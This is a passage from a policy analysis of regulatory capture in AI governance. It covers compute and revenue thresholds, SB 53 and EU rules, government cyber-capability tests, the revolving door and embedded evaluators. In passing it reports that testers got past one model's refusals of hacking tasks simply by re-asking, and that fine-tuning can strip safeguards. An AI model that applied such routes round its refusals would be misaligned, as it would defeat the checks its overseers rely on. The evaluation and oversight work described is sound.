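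Later training causes a similar problem. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, yet it can give a model new skills or remove its safeguards. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that in Europe a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while a typical fine-tuning run would use less than 3.6 × 10^23.

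A model can also make up for less training by computing more when someone uses it, for instance by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that with enough computation in use, a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26. None of the threshold rules that Ansari surveys counts this computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation and computation in use. With equal weights, a model could offset a hundredfold cut in training by computing a hundred times as much in use. But customers often decide how long a model works on a task, so the developer would not know its score before release.

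Ansari concludes that training compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not enough alone. The European rules come closer to this design. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as a systemic risk if tests show that it has "high impact capabilities", however little computation went into it. The Commission can also designate models itself, and it must update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. Under *Article 52*, developers of models above the threshold can argue that theirs should not be classed as a systemic risk. European officials can therefore add models that the threshold wrongly misses and remove those it wrongly includes, although every such decision is also an opportunity for companies to lobby.

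According to CSIS, an abandoned provision of California's SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would still have had to pass another law to cover them. Dropping the provision mostly helped small developers, which doesn't fit the accusation that incumbents designed SB 53 to burden smaller competitors.

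Legislators may have copied the 10^26 threshold to save time rather than to favor companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it, and CSIS notes that it remains the reference point for most state bills. The higher American threshold exempts the developers of about fifteen models, which companies seeking weak rules would want, so the choice is consistent with either motive. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity (how well a model predicts text) instead, but that doesn't measure danger directly either.

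### Revenue and danger

The $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws measures a developer's ability to pay, not the danger of its models. SB 53 requires the officials who review its definition of a large developer to keep it aimed at "well-resourced" companies, and the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require another law.

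Suppose two companies train identical models with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. One took in $400 million last year and the other $600 million. Expert help with a biological weapon would be equally harmful whichever model gave it, but only the larger company has to publish a safety framework and follow it. A legislator concerned only with harm would want both companies to have one, unless the cost would drive the smaller out of business and leave the public worse off.

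Revenue is somewhat related to risk when a company sells access to its model, because more customers mean more opportunities for misuse. This relationship doesn't hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that gives away its model may have millions of users and little revenue.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as capable at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

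OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap stays the same, open models will match its hacking ability between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the most recent jumps in ability. If they do, a revenue threshold could miss some very dangerous models. Small developers and those that give their models away benefit from this gap in coverage. The large developers, which Sacks accuses of capturing the law, would have to comply while some equally capable competitors would not.

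### What evaluators have measured

The best current measurements of dangerous capability concern hacking. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

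The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the simulation in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs of an AISI cyber simulation, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while the older one took 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation with help from a security firm, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

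These results measure capability, which is only one part of risk. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A legislator would still want to know what the model can do without safeguards, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model's weights.

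The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware and found a smaller advance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, "Elite".

Irregular's and AISI's findings are compatible because they bear on different parts of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability. Under that definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. The missing Elite solutions cast some doubt on whether GPT-6 Astra meets the first criterion, while Zero Energy is evidence for the second. AISI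 said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level.

AI capability is also growing faster than most legislatures can act. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year. California reviews its definitions once a year, and the legislature must then pass a bill to change them.

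Biological risk is harder to measure. A hacking test can run from start to finish in a simulation, but nobody can responsibly test whether a model would help someone make and release a pathogen, so evaluators test parts of the process. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Answering questions is much easier than growing a virus, so the result doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists biology and chemistry among the subjects in which the institute has tested more than 30 systems. Its cyber results cannot replace these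 tests, since a model may be much better at one subject than another.

### Whether the duties address these risks

SB 53 covers both hacking and biological weapons, but mainly by requiring developers to document the risks. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. If OpenAI rates a model Critical, SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum response.

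A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies by publishing a minimal document that describes its practices in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. A legislator who had seen the Zero Energy results and cared only about preventing harm would probably want some minimum standard for models like these, such as outside testing before release.

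But California's legislators had not seen those results when they passed SB 53 in September 2025. No model had completed even AISI's easier simulation by then, so the law's light duties are weak evidence that companies shaped it in their favor. If large developers now persuade the legislature not to strengthen those duties, despite the new results and without a good reason, that will be stronger evidence of capture.

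The American definition of catastrophe also excludes many serious attacks, because its thresholds are high and it counts a cyberattack only if no person meaningfully oversaw the model. Europe's definition of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights and to "society as a whole", according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Europe also requires developers to report a wider range of serious incidents. The table applies the two approaches to invented cases.

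| Event | A catastrophe under the three state laws? | A serious incident under the European rules? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| The same pathogen kills 10 people and injures nobody else | No | Yes |
| An AI agent acting alone does $300 million in damage to a power grid, and nobody is hurt | No, because the damage is below $1 billion | Yes |
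| Criminals closely direct a model in a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion in property | Probably not, because people supervised the model | Yes |
| A campaign uses a model to manipulate voters on a large scale | No | Possibly, as a violation of fundamental rights |

The fourth case is the hardest to justify on grounds of harm. The victims lose $2 billion whether or not a person supervised the model, and supervised attacks are probably more likely in the near future. The legislature may have thought ordinary criminal law was enough when a person directs the crime, but that law punishes the attacker and does not require the developer to plan for the attack.

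A narrow definition saves all large developers money, so this difference fits corrosive capture better than entry-barrier capture. But the history of the wording gives mixed evidence of capture. According to CSIS, SB 1047 would have set the damage threshold at $500 million, half the figure in the later laws. Yet California's legislators lowered the casualty threshold in SB 53 from 100 to 50 before passing it, and they were the first to add loss of control to the list of dangers. Companies would have had little reason to allow either change if they had dictated the definition.

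Europe's wider list includes vague terms such as "society as a whole", which let officials cover harmless models and let companies dispute what the law means. Ansari cites Carey's criticism that the AI Act's reliance on systemic risk leaves private actors to define critical risks. The American definition misses more harms, but companies would find its figure of 50 casualties harder to reinterpret.

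### When a serious risk has not been measured

Comparing a rule with measured risk is hardest when the risk could be enormous and nobody has measured it well. This is partly true of biological weapons and more true of losing control of a highly capable model. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and a law to prevent it would cost ten developers $5 million a year each, or $50 million in total. If the law lowered the yearly chance of the accident by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected $10 million a year, less than it costs, but a reduction of two percentage points would save $200 million, four times its cost. Legislators acting in good faith could disagree about which estimate is closer to the truth, and a company could cite whichever one suited its interests.

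Critics of precaution fear that this freedom invites capture. Without a measurement, nobody can show that a rule is too strict, and the people who understand the technology best often work for the companies that would gain from excluding competitors. An incumbent could describe a danger that only companies with similar resources seem able to manage, then ask for a licence that only they can get. If no accident followed, it could credit the licence. Metcalf's warning that AI safety has great potential for capture is most persuasive here, because Carpenter and Moss require an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, which is very difficult when the danger can't be measured.

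Waiting for proof of danger before applying a rule also makes capture more likely. Developers control access to their unreleased models and hold much of the evidence, so such a rule gives them a reason not to look for danger. They can also call every test inconclusive, and if this delays the rule by a year at a time, they may never need to defeat it. AISI's results show how quickly delay can become harmful, since less than eight months passed between the first success on its easier simulation and repeated success on a much harder one.

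Bullock adds that a government cannot build expertise in days or months, so it has to start before it knows how serious the danger is. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but objects that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Improvised decisions can also favour one company more easily than rules that apply to everyone, because there is no published standard to check them against.

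Both arguments are sound, but they don't count equally against every kind of rule. A licence that keeps out new developers does great harm if the danger turns out to be small, and the companies that hold licences will fight to keep it. Mandatory testing does much less harm, and it produces the evidence needed to decide whether to tighten the rules or drop them. A legislator who cared only about harm and had no good measurements would therefore usually start by paying for testing, preferably by testers the developers don't choose. Bullock warns that auditors whom developers choose and pay will compete by being lenient. If a danger were severe and too close to wait for test results, the legislator might restrict development, but would set a date or a test result that would end the restriction.

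A company's response to an independent test that could end a restriction can help distinguish sincere precaution from an attempt to keep out rivals. Suppose that 80% of companies seeking an entry barrier would resist such a test, and that 40% of companies that sincerely fear an accident would also resist it for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Resistance would then raise the estimated probability that a company is seeking an entry barrier from 20% to 33%. Similarly, if a company opposes a safety rule because the danger is unproven but also opposes tests that could prove the danger, a lack of evidence is probably not its real objection.

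## Movement of staff between companies and regulators

A government that wants independent tests of AI models needs people who can run the tests, and AI companies want to hire the same people. Some testers will therefore have worked for a developer or will leave to join one. In many industries, critics treat this movement, known as the revolving door, as a sign of capture. Researchers have found evidence that it can make officials more lenient, but also that it can make them stricter.

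### How the prospect of a job could change decisions

An official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently even if the company promises nothing, because the official can guess what would annoy a future employer. The likely result is corrosive capture, in which a rule stays in force but officials don't apply it to that company.

The hope of a better job can also make officials stricter. A law firm that defends companies against a regulator needs lawyers who know the rules well, so an official can earn a job there by bringing difficult cases and winning them. Officials might also favour complicated rules, because companies will later pay for help understanding them. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, call this "regulatory schooling". Needlessly complex rules can also harm the public, and they are hardest on entrants that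 can't afford to hire a former official.

Cultural capture can occur without a regulator thinking about a future job. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they know socially. In one experiment he cites, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, people made more generous offers to players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random.

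The movement of staff between regulators and companies strengthens these ties. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so officials often met lobbyists whose careers resembled their own. Kwak notes that officials' sense of identity can also work against an industry, since people who join an environmental agency probably want to protect the environment.

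The three explanations predict different behaviour.

| What to examine | Hope of a job | Display of skill | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about a future employer | More lenient than for similar companies | No more lenient, and perhaps stricter | No special favour, unless personal ties are closer |
| Decisions about other companies | Lenient only towards other possible employers | Stricter | Lenient across the industry |
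| Timing | Strongest when companies are hiring or the official is about to leave | Strongest among officials who want to leave | Little change as departure approaches |
| Officials who never leave | No leniency | No extra strictness | As lenient as those who leave |

Shared outlook is the hardest to test because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes, as Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a shared outlook also counts as capture only if the industry set out to cultivate it.

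### Evidence that officials favour future employers

The largest of the main studies concerns patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, examined about 1.02 million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office from late 2001 to 2015. Patent examiners often leave after a few years for law firms that file applications on behalf of inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's treatment of a firm as

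*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is the patent protection the examiner grants, *x* is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm, and *η* and *ε* together are the protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. Capture means *θ* is above zero. It is hard to detect because *η* may be linked to *x*. An examiner impressed by a firm's applications may approve them and also want to work there, which would look like favouritism even if *θ* were zero.

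Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each patent examiner's decisions on different firms, adjusting for how often each firm won patents from other examiners. The patent office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick easy ones from a favoured firm. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved 67 of every 100 applications from other firms would have approved roughly 76 to 79 of every 100 from the future employer.

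The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common measure of quality.

Several other results suggest that examiners were hoping for a job. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, to which they might have applied too. In the comparison with the most controls, this effect was 5.0 percentage points, against 8.5 for the employer itself. Favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not. If local friendships explained the pattern, we would expect to see it among those who stayed as well.

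But Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone made a deal, and they point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same evidence. The study shows that officials favoured firms in their decisions, which is more than most people who allege capture can show, but not that the firms did anything to cause this.

Credit-rating agencies offer a similar case in the private sector. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They used other agencies' ratings to estimate what an unbiased rating would have been. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the analysts inflated other companies' ratings. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

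Elisabeth Kempf's research on analysts at the rating agency Moody's suggests that the same person can show both skill and favouritism. Tabakovic and Wollmann report that the departing analysts she studied were more accurate overall than their colleagues. According to ProMarket, these analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities were no worse on average, but began to deteriorate during their last year at Moody's.

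### Evidence that officials become stricter

The best evidence for the display of skill comes from lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured all the lawyers' toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the SEC referred the case for criminal prosecution and whether it charged the company's chief executive.

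In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won larger amounts than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of charges against the chief executive. The difference was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. An increase in specialisation from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% more in damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

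On a few measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who later joined specialist firms if they had worked in Washington (close to senior officials) or if the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. In a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. This is some evidence against a shared outlook, although working at a law firm may affect people less than working at the company under investigation.

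The study's main limitation is that it starts after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer could have argued against filing charges at all, and the SEC does not release data on people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, of the Project On Government Oversight, raised a similar objection in The New York Times. His organisation had found that current and former SEC employees were in contact long before cases reached litigation.

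Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American banking regulators and compared their job moves with the number of severe enforcement orders in each state and year. If officials were lenient to win private-sector jobs, fewer should have left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. Instead, slightly more left, and the increase in people joining regulators was larger. When enforcement was one standard deviation higher, the flow into regulation rose by about 12% of its own standard deviation.

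Lucca and colleagues think this fits regulatory schooling better than an exchange of favours. But banks that face more enforcement probably need more people who understand regulators, and may hire them whether they were strict or lenient in office. Lucca and colleagues concede that their test is somewhat naive and can't rule out favours in individual decisions.

The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The patent and credit-rating studies compare how officials or analysts treated different companies, so they can detect a favour to one of them. The SEC and banking studies mostly compare people, places or periods, so they measure average strictness. Suppose an inspector usually fines companies $1 million. To impress employers, the inspector fines nineteen companies $1.1 million each, but fines the twentieth, a future employer, only $500,000. The average fine rises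 to $1.07 million, so the inspector looks stricter even though one company got a large favour.

Patent examiners and SEC trial lawyers also do different work. Examiners make many low-profile decisions that busy supervisors rarely overturn, while trial lawyers handle a few public cases in which they can demonstrate their skill by being tough. Even for the SEC alone, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on departing enforcement staff inconclusive. AI agencies do both kinds of work, so none of these results applies directly to them.

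### Applying the test to AI agencies

A single career move can establish little, as an appointment in September 2026 shows. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom a Bloomberg headline called a "US AI adviser", joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, explains that an agreement with California's Attorney General required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the company's board. It says the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline and looked like a public relations move during an uproar over safety.

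A critic alleging capture would need to identify something Christiano did for the government that favoured OpenAI, because the appointment alone doesn't show favouritism. OpenAI may have wanted his reputation for caution, and that motive fits an appointment based on demonstrated skill better than a reward for leniency. The state also created the vacancy, although the foundation chose who filled it.

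A more useful test would begin with the decisions officials make. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AISI evaluate models, so they could show leniency in which tests they choose, how they word the results and when they publish. Officials in the EU's AI Office could too readily accept a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk. New York's new office could let developers report less often on the models they use internally. White House staff have more discretion, since they can influence which bills the president supports and how the government uses its emergency powers.

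The three explanations predict different patterns here too. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI would treat its models more gently than Anthropic's. A tester who wants to display skill would look for serious flaws in both companies' models. If testers and developers share an outlook, the testers might concentrate on the dangers that developers worry about and neglect others, such as the military uses that concern Sarah Shoker. But the shared outlook could be correct, and an agency full of outsiders might make worse choices.

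Even a harsh finding can be ambiguous evidence of independence. AISI's report that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network is bad news about safety, but it is also good publicity for the models' capabilities. A result that the developer had a clear reason to suppress would be a better sign of independence.

Officials' investments raise a simpler problem, because someone who owns part of an AI company can profit without changing jobs. Any favouritism would probably last until they sell the investment. An official with a stake in a leading developer could have a reason to support entry barriers, while one with a stake in start-ups could have a reason to oppose rules that a disinterested official would accept.

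Defenders of the revolving door usually argue that expertise is scarce. About 88% of American banking regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. Lucca and colleagues also found that regulators with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others, when the median stay was six years. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports their warning that limits on movement could make it even harder to attract and keep talented people.

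This defence is probably stronger for AI, where developers hold much of the knowledge a regulator needs. An agency that refused to hire anyone from a developer might depend on developers to explain their own evidence, which would give developers another kind of influence. The scarcity of expertise justifies hiring these people, but it does not justify letting them decide cases about a former or future employer.

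Scarcity also means we should expect people to move between AI companies and agencies whether or not the agencies are captured. If 90% of captured agencies and 80% of others hired from the industry, learning that an agency did so would raise the estimated probability that it is captured from 20% to only 22%.

### Evaluators inside companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators to their offices. The evaluators have no legal powers, but they do some of the work that a regulator might do, and the public will rely on their reports. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for working inside companies because testing a finished model just before release comes too late to catch dangers that arise during training or internal use.

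Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the working conditions and Anthropic's power to redact. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions.

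A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms at the two companies are as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment, office space and internal tools | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
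| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially | Assessors disclose conflicts and observe cooling-off periods |

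On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged "employee level" access, but the terms of OpenAI's pilot are narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet the pledge.

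The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research also secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because a reader who doesn't know what the evaluators were unable to see could mistake a narrow review for a thorough one that found no problems.

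Delays before publication are harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. If an evaluator finds a way to steal a model's weights, publishing the method immediately would help thieves. If the finding were that managers had ignored a warning, the same delay would do nothing for safety and would give the company time to prepare a defence.

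METR has already published a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research less than twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read the private version, which was less certain, and calculated from one of its leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa objects that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence. Even so, an evaluator hoping to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish the correction.

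Critics worry more about shared outlook. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are evidence that the conditions for cultural capture exist, but a critic would still need to show that they softened METR's conclusions.

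Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison supports his argument about access, but bank supervisors are also one of Kwak's best examples of cultural capture. In 2010, staff setting up a new American consumer protection agency visited a large bank, where an executive mistook one of the bank's regular supervisors for a member of the visiting team. The supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you." Unlike METR, that supervisor's agency had legal powers over the bank, so statutory authority alone would not solve the problem. Rotating evaluators between companies would probably help, although each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

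### Records that could settle the question

Agencies could make the revolving door much easier to study by recording who took part in each decision, who recused themselves and when any official began discussing a job with a developer. Researchers could then compare how an official treated a future employer with how they treated similar companies, before and after the job became likely.

Suppose an official in New York's AI office used to approve 40% of each developer's requests to report less often. In the official's last year, the approval rate rises to 70% for the developer that later hires the official and 45% for the others. The future employer's rate has risen by 25 percentage points more than the others', which would deserve an explanation.

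However, the office may supervise too few developers, and so make too few decisions, for statistics to show much. If the future employer made only ten requests, an official with a 45% chance of approving each one would approve at least seven by chance about one time in ten. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect this kind of bias because they had a million applications. A small AI office would need to keep its staff's original recommendations and written reasons, so that an outsider could see whether a senior official had overruled the staff without a good argument.

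Cooling-off periods and disclosure rules can limit or reveal what former officials do with their connections, but they do less about favours that officials grant before they leave. The watchdog POGO describes the rule that applied to Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, when he joined a law firm. For a year, he could not personally appear before the SEC for the firm's clients, but he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. The SEC also requires former employees to file a notice if they represent clients before it within two years of leaving.

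Recusal deals with those favours more directly, if it starts as soon as an official discusses a job. It would still not prevent some of the leniency found in the patent study, because examiners also favoured firms that never hired them. An agency could reduce that risk by having someone with no plans to join the industry review a random sample of decisions. Since 2010, American law has required credit-rating agencies to review an analyst's work after the analyst joins a company they helped to rate, and AI regulators could do the same with their own staff.

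For evaluators inside companies, the most useful record would be a public list of redactions and delays, with the reason for each and who requested it. An independent reader with access to the full text could then report whether the company had mostly removed technical secrets or unfavourable conclusions.

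## Companies' part in drafting rules and supplying evidence

Most of the people who write AI rules learn how developers build and test their models largely from what developers choose to tell them, and they sometimes borrow developers' wording as well. Unlike an evaluator working inside Anthropic, they can't ask for documents that a company hasn't mentioned. Even an official who cared only about the public would have to get information from the companies, although the result can look like capture.

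### When an honest regulator defers to industry

The political scientist Nolan McCarty took up this problem in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013), after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Some American reformers wanted to break up the large banks, and their opponents wanted the government to stay out. McCarty recounts that Congress took a middle course and gave regulators more power to monitor the banks. That works only if the regulators understand what they are monitoring.

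McCarty (2017), in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, presents a mathematical model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a company. Only the company knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn about their effects only by watching how the company regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer the outcome comes to what the company wants.

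A simpler calculation shows why an honest official might accept this. Imagine a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, on which the regulator thinks 7 would be best for the public and the company wants 5. The company knows how to write a rule that comes out at exactly 5. The regulator, working alone, aims for 7 but misses. If the harm grows with the square of the distance from 7, the regulator should accept the company's rule when

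(distance between the two aims)² < (typical size of the regulator's own mistakes)²

The left-hand side, the harm from accepting the company's rule, is 4. A regulator that typically misses by one point causes harm of 1 by working alone, so it should ignore the company. A regulator that typically misses by three points causes harm of 9, so it should accept the company's rule. An outsider would then see the company get exactly what it asked for, although the regulator had done the best it could for the public. If this second regulator hired testers who cut its typical miss to 1.5 points, the harm from working alone would fall to 2.25, and it should stop deferring to the company.

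Moss and Carpenter, whose book includes McCarty's chapter, conclude that an industry's advantage in a complex field does not prove capture. Deferring to industry may even serve the public better than banning an activity or leaving it unregulated. But they also warn against treating complexity as an inescapable problem, since regulation can itself produce information, as when the government reviews new drugs.

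Ignorance and capture lead to different behaviour once a regulator can check companies' claims. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, runs its own tests of AI models' hacking ability, so it doesn't need to take a developer's word for the results. If a regulator with tests like these still accepted whatever developers proposed, ignorance would be a poor explanation.

McCarty's model also predicts that a company will put less effort into regulating itself if the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will take advantage of the work. SB 53 may create a similar incentive, because a detailed safety framework gives California's Attorney General more promises to enforce. A cautious lawyer might therefore recommend a vague one. xAI's minimal document fits this prediction, although xAI might have written it without any such fear.

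Regulators can also defer to companies to hide that they don't understand an argument. Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, model banks that search for arguments against tighter regulation. Weak banks, which most need strict rules, have more trouble finding good arguments, but a sophisticated bank can produce one that the regulator doesn't understand. An official who worries about looking incompetent won't admit this and approves the bank anyway. More expertise would help, as in McCarty's model, but so would letting officials admit they don't follow an argument without damaging their careers.

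Insulating a regulator from companies may bring its decisions closer to the public's wishes, but it also reduces the information available for making them. Tai (2019) points out in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies pay to produce information partly because they hope to influence the rules. Laws that compel disclosure avoid some of this trade-off, because a company must report an incident whether or not it gains anything. But legislators can only require information they know to ask for.

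### Too much information

A company can also gain influence by giving a regulator too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture, which she defines as the use of excessive information, and the burden of processing it, to gain control over a regulator's decisions.

When an American federal agency proposes a rule, the law requires it to invite public comments and consider all of them. Comments don't have to be short or clear, and a company that may later challenge the rule in court has good reason to put every possible objection on the record. Groups with little money can't keep up with all the letters, meetings, technical reports and petitions, so they drop out even if the company hasn't persuaded them. The agency then loses the people most likely to tell it which of the company's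 points are weak.

Suppose a consumer group has one analyst, who can read 50 pages a day. A 1,000-page record takes 20 working days, which leaves time to write a reply within a 60-day comment period. A 10,000-page record takes 200 working days. A company with ten analysts could read it in 20.

Wagner stresses that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. If the overload is accidental, it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture, which requires intent. The public may still get a worse rule, and the same reforms would help whether or not the overload is deliberate. Wagner proposes that courts should defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups has taken part, and that agency experts should get a chance to develop ideas before interest groups can pressure them. She would also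 set powerful companies against one another. That could work well in AI, where developers know enough to spot the gaps in each other's claims and often disagree about the law.

A legislature can ignore a letter, so this problem was probably less serious when California wrote SB 53 than it would be if a federal agency wrote detailed technical rules under the Great American AI Act.

### Studies of influence on American rules

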